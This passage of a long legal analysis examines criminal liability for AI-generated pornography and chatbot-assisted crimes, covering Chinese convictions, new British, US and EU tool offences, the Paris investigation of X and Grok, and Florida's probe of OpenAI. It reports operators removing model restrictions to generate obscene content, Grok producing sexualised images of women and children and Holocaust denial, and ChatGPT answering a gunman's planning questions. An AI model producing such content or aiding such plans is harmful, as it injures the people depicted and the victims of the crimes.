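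In the Yuyao case, investigators examined a random sample of 12,500 still images and classified more than 9,000 as obscene, nearly twice the threshold for the highest sentencing range. If the sample was representative, about 270,000 of the 370,000 still images were obscene, more than fifty times the threshold. Investigators also classified more than 5,000 of the animated images as obscene. Read literally, the interpretation required a sentence of at least ten years for each principal offender, unless there was a legal ground for reducing it.

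The court instead found the circumstances "serious" and gave sentences near the bottom of that range. Judge Zhu said that generative AI easily produces pictures in bulk, so courts should reasonably discount quantities inflated by the technology. She said they should consider how far the material spread and what harm it did. She also said they should distinguish pictures made in bulk from those made on request, and public distribution from a private exchange with one customer.

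In 2004 a person with 5,000 obscene pictures online was almost certainly a dealer with a large audience. An image generator can make that many for a few customers, each of whom may look at a picture once and ask for another. Income is therefore a better measure of the scale of such a business, and the 170,000 yuan earned here falls in the "serious" range, which the court chose. The published accounts don't say whether the judges relied on that figure.

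In 2017 the same two bodies had given courts similar flexibility in cases involving cloud storage, where one account can hold an enormous collection. They told courts not to rely only on the number of files, but also to consider the spread of the material, the profits and whether minors were involved. The Beijing court in the Kuaibo case had likewise found the circumstances only "serious", although police had identified 21,251 obscene videos and 500 would have been enough for the highest range.

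No such instruction exists for generative AI, and one local judgment does not bind other Chinese courts. A court elsewhere could apply the 2004 figures as written and impose sentences of ten years or more on people who did exactly what Zheng's team did. Discounting images because they are quick to make also has a drawback, since the most productive services benefit most, even though some of the Yuyao pictures showed sexual violence.

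The AlienChat sentences are harder to explain by income. The app took in about 21 times as much money as the Yuyao service and exceeded the highest thresholds for both fees and members, yet Wang's sentence was only two months longer than the longest in Yuyao. The judges may have treated text as less harmful than pictures, or private chats as less harmful than public posts. They may also have found the circumstances especially serious and then reduced the sentences for mitigating factors. If the court put the case in either of the higher sentencing ranges, it must have made some such reduction to reach Li's eighteen months.

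### Seven sellers in Wucheng

In Wucheng, a district of Jinhua in the same province, the defendants were the people who typed the prompts. The main defendant, surnamed Chen, was a restaurant waiter who learned from a blogger how to make obscene pictures with AI software. He joined groups for fans of Chinese comics, let members vote on which characters to depict, and sold sets of pictures for 5 to 20 yuan (about $0.70 to $2.80) each. He eventually controlled dozens of groups.

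A fan who had paid 10 yuan for what he thought was a custom comic complained to police in January 2026. Police found six other people using similar methods. Together the seven had sold more than 130,000 obscene images over more than a year and made about 160,000 yuan, according to 中国新闻周刊's *确认了：系淫秽物品！陈某（00后）等7人获刑* (2026). On 26 October the court convicted all seven of producing, copying, selling and disseminating obscene materials for profit. It sentenced them to between eight months and two years, all suspended. The judgment is final. Cao's *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (2026) reported in April that police in Jinhua had detained eight suspects in what appears to be the same case. It is unclear what happened to the eighth.

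The total income was almost the same as in Yuyao, and the defendants had chosen, adjusted and sold the pictures themselves, so they were clearly the makers. Yet all seven received suspended sentences. One likely explanation is that prosecutors treated them as separate sellers and based each person's charge on that person's own sales. They identified sales by typical payment amounts, such as 5, 10 or 15 yuan, and excluded transfers from friends. The average was about 23,000 yuan each, below the 50,000 yuan threshold for "serious" circumstances. The Yuyao defendants had run one business together, so each could be held responsible for all of its income.

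The prosecutors also avoided counting the images. The sellers averaged more than 18,000 each, which would have put most of them in the highest sentencing range, with at least ten years in prison. As in Yuyao, the authorities evidently didn't think the number of files measured the seriousness of the crime.

The defendants also benefited from having no criminal records and from handing over their profits, admitting guilt and accepting the proposed punishment after their arrest. Chinese courts can suspend a prison sentence only if it is three years or less, so even the shortest Yuyao term, three years and one month, was too long to suspend.

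Chinese courts do not necessarily punish operators more severely than users. A seller with 200,000 yuan in sales would face the same sentencing range as Zheng. But an operator usually has many customers and keeps records of them all, so prosecutors can attribute far more material and money to it than to one person selling pictures in fan groups.

### The maker of the underlying model

No charges were reported against the foreign companies whose language models the operators used in the AlienChat and Yuyao cases. The reasoning in both cases favours these companies, because the courts treated the models' restrictions as safeguards and the operators as the makers of the output because they had overcome them. On this reasoning, a developer that included reasonable safeguards, gave an operator the same access as everyone else and knew nothing about the sexual service would have neither substantial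 control over the service nor the required intent.

This protection depends on the safeguards. If a Chinese company trained a model specifically for sexual conversation, or removed the filters at an operator's request and took a share of the fees, a court could apply the Yuyao test to that company directly, because it would have shaped the output and profited from it. The argument would be much weaker against a company that released an image model for anyone to download. Even if the filters were easy to remove, that company could not see or stop what Zheng's team did on the team's own servers.

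The AlienChat trial court's use of the 2023 measures could cause more trouble for developers in China. The measures treat a company that offers a model through a programming interface as a provider, so it also has a producer's responsibility for the content. If that responsibility alone could make someone a criminal producer, a developer might be guilty along with its customer. The court's finding that Wang and Li played the decisive role weighs against that result, because two companies can share a regulatory duty even when only one of them has removed the restrictions.

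Zhou's argument about the foreign model could also have shifted attention to its developer. If the model was prone to sexual replies even when the prompt did not encourage them, the company that trained it had contributed to the output. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the company meant to profit from obscene material, and a flaw in a general-purpose model is weak evidence of that. Regulators can act without such proof. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a new rule on companion services led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw theirs in 2026.

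## Can making or selling a tool built for abuse be a crime in itself?

The Yuyao defendants adapted a general model and ran it as a service, so the court could treat them as the makers of its pictures. Someone who adapts a model and only sells copies of it is harder to convict, because he has made no pictures himself and may not know who his buyers are. Prosecutors can try to prove complicity, but that usually requires a crime by a buyer and evidence that the seller knew of it or wanted it. Some legislatures have avoided both requirements by making the tool itself illegal.

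### The British offence for child abuse tools

Offenders take an off-the-shelf image model, train it further on abuse imagery or on pictures of one particular child, and sell the result, according to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Every abuse image from such a model was already illegal in the UK, but the model itself was not. A seller might have been guilty of assisting an offence under the Serious Crime Act 2007, even if no buyer committed one, but prosecutors would have had to prove that he believed a buyer would.

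Section 72 of the 2026 Act removes that burden by banning making, adapting, possessing or supplying such a tool. It also covers electronic information made for "facilitating" the creation of the images, so a small add-on file that does nothing until someone loads it into a general model would qualify.

People who possess or supply a tool can use the defence that they didn't know what it was, but people who make or adapt one can't, probably because the prosecution must already show that the maker built it for abuse. Someone who receives a tool without asking for it also has a defence if they don't keep it for an unreasonable time. A person sentenced to a year or more goes on the sex offenders register. British companies can commit the offence through acts abroad.

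Scotland's version is narrower. Under Part 5 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it covers tools for making photographs and images that look like photographs, but not drawings or cartoons. Someone who runs a website built around such a tool could also be charged under the Act with running a site to facilitate child sexual abuse, which carries up to ten years in prison, twice the maximum for the tool offence.

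Neither offence was in force in August 2026, and no start date appears to have been announced since, so nobody could have been charged with either. Prosecutors won't be able to use section 72 against people for selling a model before it takes effect, but they will be able to use it against anyone who still has a copy afterwards, because possession is an offence for as long as the person keeps the copy.

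### The offence for nudify apps

A separate British offence, aimed at nudify apps, came into force sooner. Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The maximum sentence is three years.

The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the thing was made or supplied for that use, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the supplier wanted anyone to be humiliated. A site that describes itself as entertainment but offers little except undressing photographs would probably be caught by this test, whatever its owner claims to have meant. But English courts presume that a serious crime requires a guilty mind unless Parliament clearly provides otherwise, so the first defendant may argue that prosecutors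 must at least prove he knew what his tool was for.

*Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026) says the offence covers all intimate image generators, whether or not the people pictured agree. It therefore includes a service that lets adult performers make pictures of themselves. The service's owner would have to rely on a defence of having taken "all reasonable steps" to prevent images made without consent, which might mean checking that each customer is the person in the photograph. Hanson and Levitt, both ministers, wanted the ban to target the people and companies who design and supply the tools. It doesn't punish customers, who can instead be prosecuted for making or requesting the images.

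According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*, both tool offences apply to companies as well as individuals. The law firm DWF's police guide to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* advises officers to secure devices, account details and platform records early, because people can quickly alter or delete this evidence. The Home Office then published its police guidance on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), on 15 October. By early December there appeared to be no public report of a charge.

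### Telling a specialised tool from a general one

Most image models can be misused, so these offences depend on what a tool was made to do rather than what it can do. The Home Office says that section 72 "will not criminalise AI developers", but the Act contains no exemption for them. Developers are protected because the offence covers only things made or adapted for creating abuse images, which excludes a general model released for ordinary use.

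Parliament made this clearer in March 2026 by rewriting the offence in two parts. The first covers making or adapting a thing for the banned use, and the second covers possessing or supplying a thing made or adapted for that use. Hansard (2026) records that Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, described the amendments as minor drafting changes. Under the new wording, a person who keeps an unmodified general model on a laptop does not possess an illegal tool, even if they intend to misuse it.

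Courts have faced a similar question over hacking software, since criminals may use the same program to find weak passwords that companies use to test their own security. In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered an offence of making or supplying programs whose purpose is to commit computer crimes. It held that a program must have been developed or modified with the intention of using it for such crimes, not merely be suitable for them. Under Crown Prosecution Service guidance in England, prosecutors consider whether a hacking tool was developed primarily for crime, is sold through legitimate channels and has many lawful users.

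Under the same approach, a court considering an image model would look at its training data, name, advertising and default settings, and at the seller's messages to customers. A model trained on abuse imagery would be an easy case, as would one advertised as able to reproduce a named child.

A harder case is a model that someone adapts for lawful adult pornography but some buyers use to make child abuse images. Under section 72, the maker could argue that he adapted it for a different use. Learning later that some customers misuse it doesn't change that purpose, although a seller who then began advertising to those customers would be at much greater legal risk. The nudify offence is stricter, because a court considers all the circumstances as a reasonable person would see them, and those could include continued sales after repeated complaints.

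### Crimes and fines in other countries

Few other places have criminalized the tool itself. Tennessee did so in 2025, making it a felony to possess, distribute or produce software "specifically designed" to create AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Production is a class B felony, which carries eight to thirty years in prison, far more than the British maximum. It is unclear whether prosecutors have used the law.

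Since January 2026, Texas has banned developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't fix. The word "sole" makes the ban easy to evade, since a developer could point to almost any other use. Minnesota's legislation on nudify services, first introduced in 2025, also relies on civil penalties, of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use.

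In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to add AI systems for making CSAM or non-consensual sexual images to the practices banned by the AI Act. The ban also covers systems supplied without reasonable measures to prevent such images, and companies have until 2 December 2026 to comply. A company that breaks it faces a regulatory fine, not criminal liability. The European Parliament had separately asked for the new directive on child sexual abuse to criminalise AI systems designed or adapted primarily for such offences. Negotiators reached a deal on the directive in June, but it had not yet been formally adopted at that point.

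| Rule | What makes a tool unlawful | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales, child abuse tools | Made or adapted for creating the images | Crime, up to 5 years; not in force by August 2026 |
| England and Wales, nudify tools | A reasonable person would think it was for that use | Crime, up to 3 years; in force |
| Tennessee, CSAM software | "Specifically designed" for it | Crime, up to 30 years for production |
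| Texas, CSAM and deepfake systems | "Sole intent" of producing them | Civil penalty, up to $200,000 per violation |
| EU AI Act, CSAM and non-consensual sexual images | Purpose, or lack of reasonable safeguards | Regulatory fine, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover |

South Korea has taken another approach. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) calls the country's law on sexual deepfakes one of the most comprehensive. The offences she lists concern the images, not the tools used to make them. Korea may have less need of a tool offence because making a deepfake is a crime there even if nobody shares it, so a person who runs a bot that makes them on request can be charged as a maker or an accomplice. Korean police began investigating eight such bots on Telegram in 2024.

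### Why nudify sites have mostly faced civil cases

In August 2024 David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, sued the operators of sixteen nudify websites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. He sued under California's unfair competition law, which lets a city attorney seek court orders and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation against businesses that break other laws. He cited state and federal laws on deepfakes, intimate images and child pornography. By June 2025 ten of the sites were offline or no longer available in California, and one company, Briver, had agreed to pay $100,000 and to stay out of the business.

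Other authorities have also used powers short of prosecution. In October 2025 Italy's data protection authority barred ClothOff, a nudify app run by a company in the British Virgin Islands, from processing Italian users' data. The schoolboys in Almendralejo had reportedly used ClothOff, but no charge against its operators appears to have been reported. Australia's online safety regulator warned a British company that ran popular nudify sites, and the company withdrew from Australia in November 2025. If that company still supplied such a tool after June 2026, it could be prosecuted in England, because the new offence also covers what British companies do abroad.

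None of these authorities has fully explained in public why nobody was prosecuted, but several reasons are apparent. Chiu's office brings civil cases, while the district attorney prosecutes felonies in San Francisco. A civil case was also easier to prove, because a claim under the unfair competition law requires no proof of intent and the city had to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities.

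A greater obstacle is probably that there was often no crime for a site's owner to aid. Making a fake nude of an adult and keeping it private is not an offence under American federal law, and was not one in England until February 2026. An owner could be an accomplice to a customer who later posted the picture, but prosecutors would have to show that the owner intended to help with the posting. Pictures of minors are different because producing them is itself a crime, and a site that advertised them would have little defence.

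Finding the owner can be just as difficult. Operators hide behind shell companies and false names, and rent servers in one country while living in another. A civil plaintiff can sue unnamed defendants and ask a court to order a domain company or payment processor to stop serving them, but a criminal court normally needs the defendant present. Extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries, so an offence that exists in only a few countries is a weak basis for a request. IBTimes UK's *The Law Caught Up With AI Deepfakes* (2026) lists anonymity, platform data and borders as obstacles to prosecuting people who make deepfakes with Grok. These obstacles are at least as serious when prosecuting the owners of nudify sites.

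### Chinese sellers of tools and tutorials

Chinese sellers often work openly on domestic platforms, which makes them easier to find. In April 2026 China Central Television reported that people were selling online lessons in making pornography with AI while claiming to promote technology. According to Cao, some promised that buyers could evade detection, and others sold lists of prompt words for less than 10 yuan (about $1.50).

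The OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content* mentions convictions of people who sold AI tools and tutorials for pornographic material. This is weak evidence of how Chinese law treats sellers, because the entry is a machine-written summary that names no defendant, court, offence or sentence, and no judgment appears to be public.

The choice of offence matters because making obscene pictures for private use is not a crime in China. Article 295 of the Criminal Law, which punishes teaching criminal methods with up to five years in prison in ordinary cases, therefore covers lessons in selling such pictures but not lessons in making them for oneself. Article 287-1 punishes setting up websites or chat groups for illegal activities, or posting information about making or selling obscene materials, with up to three years. A seller who includes obscene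 samples with the lesson could instead be guilty of selling or disseminating obscene materials for profit, which carries much higher maximum sentences.

Prosecutors might also argue that the tool itself is obscene material, as the AlienChat trial court reportedly said of that app. That argument would be a stretch for a general image program with a list of prompts, which contains nothing obscene until someone runs it. Lei Jiamao, a lawyer from Hebei province quoted by Cao, says much AI-generated sexual content may not meet the legal test for obscenity, and calls for stronger administrative penalties.

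Britain's 2026 Act will deal more directly with tutorials on making child abuse images, by extending an existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to cover them. The Internet Watch Foundation has found such tutorials circulating since 2023. The extension was not in force by August either. It covers only images of children, so a guide to making fake nudes of adults would have to count as a "thing" for generating them under the nudify offence. No court has considered whether it would.

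### Open-weight models and the people who test them

Shutting down a website stops its customers from using the tool. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, so convicting the person who made an adapted version does not remove the copies already on other people's computers. The British offence for child abuse tools deals with this by making possession a crime. The nudify offence does not cover possession, so someone who keeps an undressing model at home commits no offence until he makes or requests a picture, or passes the model on.

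Like section 72, the nudify offence exempts sites that unknowingly host an illegal tool and remove it promptly. A model-sharing site can apply that rule more easily to a file with an explicit name than to one whose purpose shows only when someone runs it. The "all reasonable steps" defence is also harder to use for someone who adapts and publishes an open-weight model than for a website owner, because a website can refuse requests and check customers, while the next user of a downloaded model may remove its filters.

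Researchers may have to make a model produce CSAM to find out whether it will, and in Britain making the image is a crime whatever the reason. Possessing a specialised model will also become a crime, even if the purpose is to study it. The tool offences contain defences for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for the communications regulator, Ofcom. An independent researcher could try to rely on the first defence, but would have to prove that purpose in court after being charged.

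The 2026 Act therefore also lets ministers permit approved organisations to possess these tools for purposes such as testing what they can do. Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability* reports a plan for designated AI companies and child safety bodies to examine models and check their safeguards. It links the urgency to a rise in reports of AI-generated CSAM to the watchdog, from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025.

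Approval in advance gives a tester far more certainty than a defence at trial. But the government chooses the testers, and it is likely to choose large companies and established charities, which may have little contact with the hobbyists who adapt open-weight models. A university group or volunteer moderator who finds a suspect file would be safer reporting it to the Internet Watch Foundation or the police than running it to see what it does.

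## Has the developer of a general-purpose model been prosecuted?

As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged the developer of a general-purpose model with a crime over the model's output. Two investigations have come closest to a charge. Prosecutors in Paris have asked judges to make Elon Musk and the companies behind the chatbot Grok formal suspects, partly because Grok produced sexual images and Holocaust denial. Florida's attorney general is investigating whether OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shares criminal responsibility for a shooting at a university.

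### How the Paris investigation came to include Grok

The French case began with complaints about the algorithm that decides which posts people see on X, Musk's social network. On 12 January 2025 Eric Bothorel, a member of the National Assembly, complained to the authorities that X had reduced the range of opinions on the platform and that Musk had personally intervened in its management. A cybersecurity official in the French public administration filed a second complaint. In July the Paris prosecutor's office opened a criminal investigation into X and its senior managers (Hendrix 2026, *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*). X called the investigation politically motivated and said it had not complied with French demands, which by its account included access to the algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts.

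The case first involved generative AI in November 2025, after Grok wrote posts in French that questioned the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. In late December, Grok began producing many sexualised images of women and children at users' request. Bothorel and another legislator, Arthur Delaporte, reported the images on 2 January 2026, and prosecutors added them to the existing investigation, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but later investigations found that the restrictions did not fully work.

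On 3 February officials searched X's Paris offices. They summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive until July 2025, for voluntary interviews on 20 April. Prosecutors called their approach "constructive" and said they wanted X to comply with French law. X called the search "staged" and the allegations "baseless", and Musk called it a "political attack".

Musk did not appear on 20 April. On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge of the case, as Reuters reported in *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

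### The suspected offences that concern Grok's output

The prosecutors listed nine suspected offences in May. Six concern X's algorithm, personal data, private messages or the use of the platform for illegal transactions. The other three concern CSAM, sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial.

Prosecutors allege complicity in possessing CSAM images and in distributing them as an organised group. Distribution by an organised group carries up to ten years in prison and a fine of €500,000, or five times that fine for a company. The prosecutors' statement does not mention Grok in this allegation, so they may also suspect X of helping to distribute images that users made elsewhere.

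Under the French Penal Code, an accomplice is someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit a crime, even without wanting it to succeed. This test is easier to meet than the American one. In 2021 France's highest criminal court applied it to Lafarge, a cement company accused of paying armed groups in Syria. The court held that a company could be an accomplice to crimes against humanity if it knew of them when it paid, even if it only wanted to keep its factory open.

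A prosecutor would therefore have to show what xAI, the Musk company that developed Grok, and X knew, and when. The companies could plausibly say that they did not know in the first days how people were using the image generator. That defense became much weaker after French legislators complained and, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, 35 American attorneys general demanded that xAI do more. French courts also usually require an accomplice to do something, rather than merely fail to stop a crime. Prosecutors would presumably point to the decision to offer the image generator and keep it running.

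The sexual deepfake offence punishes distributing a sexual montage, or sexual content "generated by algorithmic processing", that reproduces someone's image or words without consent. It most obviously applies to a person who posts a fake online. On X, users requested the pictures and Grok made and published them, so a court could treat the user as the distributor and the company as an accomplice, or treat the company itself as a distributor.

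In February the prosecutors described all the suspected offences as complicity, but in their May list they used the word only for CSAM. They may now regard the companies or their managers as distributors of the deepfakes, though a press statement is weak evidence of their legal theory. A company could be fined at most €375,000 for each offence, while individuals could go to prison, so the charge is a greater threat to the individuals than to xAI.

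The allegation of Holocaust denial is the most unusual. French law has punished denying crimes against humanity since 1990, with up to a year in prison, and prosecutors say Grok "facilitated" the offence. No person wrote the posts about Auschwitz, and nobody has suggested that anyone at xAI told Grok to write them. The defence could argue that the model made an error the company did not want. French law also generally excludes companies from liability for press offences such as this one and instead places it on the person responsible for publication. The prosecutors' description of Musk as the "de facto and de jure" manager of X therefore has some importance, but he would be liable only if he had the state of mind the offence requires.

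Even a conviction might do little to clarify developers' liability, because xAI both made Grok and ran it. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a civil case over the same images, describes xAI as developing Grok and distributing it to consumers through X. The operator of a chatbot decides what it may draw and whether its replies appear in public. A court using something like the Yuyao court's test of substantial control could convict xAI for how it ran the service, without deciding whether a company is liable if it only trains a model and sells access to others.

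### Whether Musk and his companies are formal suspects

An investigating judge can place someone under formal investigation (*mise en examen*) if there is serious or consistent evidence that they took part in an offence. The suspect can then read the case file and ask the judge to order further inquiries. The judge may later drop the case or send it to trial, so the step falls short of a decision to prosecute and is closer to an American target letter than to a conviction.

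The prosecutors asked the judges to make X.AI Holdings Corp, X Corp, xAI, Musk and Yaccarino suspects. The judges can summon them to do this, and if they do not appear, can issue a warrant that has the same effect.

The judges had apparently not placed Musk under formal investigation by 28 August 2026. *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026) reported that day that Brousse, the deputy prosecutor who heads the Paris office's cybercrime section, was calling for them to do so in a forthcoming book about her work. It is unclear whether the judges have acted since. By arguing her case in a book while the judges are considering it, Brousse also gives the defence material for its claim that the investigation is political.

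The United States has refused to assist the investigation, and most of the evidence about what xAI's staff knew and decided is probably there, beyond the reach of a search in Paris. A French court can still try a defendant who doesn't attend, but a judgment against Musk would be hard to enforce while he stayed in a country unwilling to extradite him. Holocaust denial is also protected speech in the United States, so it would be a weak basis for an extradition request.

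### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted murder, and intend to seek the death penalty (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). More than 200 messages between Ikner and an AI chatbot are in evidence. His trial was due to begin on 19 October 2026 (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*).

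Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI on 21 April 2026. His prosecutors had read chat logs in which Ikner asked ChatGPT about guns and ammunition, and when and where he would find the most people on campus. Ikner also asked how Florida punishes school shooters and how many victims it takes to attract media attention, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026).

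Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026). He later widened the investigation to include the killing of two doctoral students at the University of South Florida. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reports that the suspect in that case had allegedly asked ChatGPT about disposing of a body and whether neighbours could hear a gunshot.

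OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available on the internet and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". It also says it gave the police information about Ikner's account after the shooting, and that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes. As of September, the investigation was still open and Uthmeier had announced no charges against OpenAI.

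### Would a person who gave the same answers be guilty?

Uthmeier's theory relies on Florida's law of principals. Under the statute, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *Principal in first degree* (2024), anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" an offence that is committed or attempted may be punished as if they had committed it, even if they weren't present. Uthmeier said that a human in the chatbot's place would therefore be "a principal in first-degree murder", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026).

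The statute does not mention intent, but Florida juries receive a more demanding instruction. The Florida First District Court of Appeal quoted and upheld it in *Orinthid Jabbar Hayes v. State of Florida* (2013), a robbery case. Under the instruction, the defendant must have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and must have said or done something that was meant to, and did, encourage, assist or advise the perpetrator.

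If Ikner had asked a fellow student only when the student union was busiest, and the student had answered with no idea why he was asking, the student would have committed no crime. A student who had read all the questions, including those about punishment and media attention, and kept answering would be in far more trouble. A jury could infer from the whole conversation that this student wanted the shooting to happen, but it would not have to, because someone can know what a friend plans without intending it and may answer out of disbelief, indifference or bravado.

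Uthmeier's comparison is therefore plausible for a human who saw and understood everything, though he states it too confidently. Laura Sheppard, the criminal law instructor who wrote the Daily Journal article, agrees that a person in ChatGPT's place would be an accomplice, because Ikner had made his intentions clear. Others dispute how clear they were. The College Fix reports the argument that he asked hundreds of questions about basic facts. His intentions would be harder to infer if the alarming messages were a small part of a long and mostly ordinary conversation.

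### From the chatbot to the company

Even if the comparison is right, it only shows that an imaginary person would be guilty. ChatGPT can't be a defendant, so prosecutors would have to find the required intent in OpenAI's employees. No employee is known to have read Ikner's messages before the shooting, and someone who had never heard of him could hardly have consciously intended that he kill people. The engineers intended ChatGPT to help its users, but that general aim doesn't amount to wanting any particular crime. Sheppard expects OpenAI's developers to rely on the *Lauria* case, because they had no stake in the crime and gave Ikner the same service as everyone else.

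The subpoenas suggest that Uthmeier is looking for something different. His office asked for OpenAI's policies and training materials from March 2024 to April 2026 on users' threats to harm others or themselves, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. It also asked for organisation charts and lists of employees working on ChatGPT on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. Uthmeier said he wanted to know "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what".

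Evidence of this kind might show that managers knew some users would plan violence with ChatGPT and did too little about it. Jones Walker compares it with the evidence in a New Mexico civil case, where a jury found Meta liable after hearing that the company had been repeatedly warned about harm to children and kept the design choices that contributed to it. Such evidence could support a charge of recklessness, but it would not meet the jury instruction on principals, because ignoring a general risk of violence is not the same as intending a murder. The phrase "should have done" describes negligence, which is even further from intent.

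There is better evidence of knowledge in a February 2026 shooting in British Columbia, because OpenAI employees knew about one particular person's conversations. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged attacker's account, and that employees considered alerting the police but the company decided not to. OpenAI had banned the account months before the attack, and the user opened another. But the employees' silence did not amount to aiding the attack, and people generally have no legal duty to report a stranger's possible future crime. The attack also took place in Canada, so Florida could at most use it to show what OpenAI knew about such risks, and it happened ten months after the Tallahassee shooting.

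### Did the answers help the gunman?

Prosecutors would also have to connect ChatGPT's answers to the attack. Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights website, noted that it was unclear whether Ikner had followed the chatbot's advice on weapons. Investigators say he used his stepmother's former service weapon, which suggests he took a gun that was available to him. The answers about timing are more closely connected to the attack, since he had asked when the student union was busiest and the shooting took place near it.

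OpenAI's argument that the information was freely available is more useful against a charge that OpenAI itself caused the deaths than against a charge of being a principal. The jury instruction on principals requires that the defendant's words actually assisted or advised the perpetrator, not that the crime would have failed without them. A getaway driver, for example, is still liable if the robber could have taken a taxi. Against a charge of causing the deaths, the defence could say that Ikner would have found the same answers elsewhere and that the decision to shoot was his.

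Law professors interviewed for The Star's *Can ChatGPT be charged in a murder?* (2026) thought the most plausible charges were recklessness or negligence, which are often misdemeanours. In Florida, however, manslaughter by "culpable negligence", meaning reckless disregard for human life, carries up to fifteen years in prison for an individual. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah said a compelling case would probably need internal documents showing that OpenAI had recognised the risks without taking them seriously enough. He thought a conviction without such documents was possible in theory but difficult in practice.

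Any prosecution would also have to deal with the First Amendment, because the alleged help consisted of words. The closest precedent is probably *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a civil case in which a federal appeals court allowed victims' relatives to sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a murder manual, after a contract killer followed its instructions. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has not conceded this, and a general chatbot has far more lawful uses than a murder manual.

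### Uthmeier's proposal for a new offence

On 8 September 2026 Uthmeier proposed legislation that would let Florida impose criminal penalties on companies whose AI products take part in crimes. The legislation would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes such a product, including one with "practical control" over its design, training, deployment or safety settings. Penalties could include large fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of the company's business in the state. According to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*, legislators would not consider a bill before the next regular session begins in March unless someone calls a special session.

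The proposal implies that existing law may not be enough, and Uthmeier had already said that his investigation was in "uncharted territory". If his theory of principals were as strong as he suggested in April, he would have less need for a new offence. But legislatures often pass laws to remove doubt, so the proposal is not an admission that OpenAI has committed no crime. Uthmeier also had political reasons to propose a new offence, because he was standing for election in November.

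Uthmeier's office did not publish a draft or say what a company would have to know or intend to be guilty. That requirement would largely determine how far the new law departs from the existing one. Prosecutors would have almost as much difficulty as they do now if they had to prove that managers knew of a specific plan. If control were enough, a developer would be guilty whenever its chatbot gave useful advice to a criminal, however good the safeguards. Practical control resembles the Yuyao court's substantial control, but the defendants in that case had removed a model's safeguards.

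Some crimes in American law require no guilty mind. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the problem. Such offences mostly concern dangerous products and carry modest penalties. Florida could try to treat chatbots the same way, but regulating a chatbot's output would raise constitutional objections that warehouse sanitation rules do not. A new law also could not apply to the 2025 shooting.

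Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke University, argued in the Star article that prosecutions are no substitute for federal regulation. Regulation could specify in advance when companies must alert the police about a user. Without such a rule, a prosecutor asks a jury to decide afterwards what the company should have done. The threat of prosecution might also lead companies to report many more innocent conversations. Jones Walker notes that courts have been wary of forcing intermediaries to monitor everything people write.

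Florida's prosecutors have had no such difficulty prosecuting users. Uthmeier's office says that a man who possessed CSAM, some of it AI-generated, was sentenced to 135 years in prison, and that another man faces 100 charges, 46 of them over AI-generated material.

### Civil cases against OpenAI

Uthmeier has also brought a civil case, which doesn't depend on the theory of principals. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while ignoring internal warnings and putting children at risk. In late September the state asked the judge to temporarily halt the development of new OpenAI models until the company adopts further safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). The request is part of the civil suit (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI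 development with new filing*), so a judge could grant it without finding that anyone had committed a crime.

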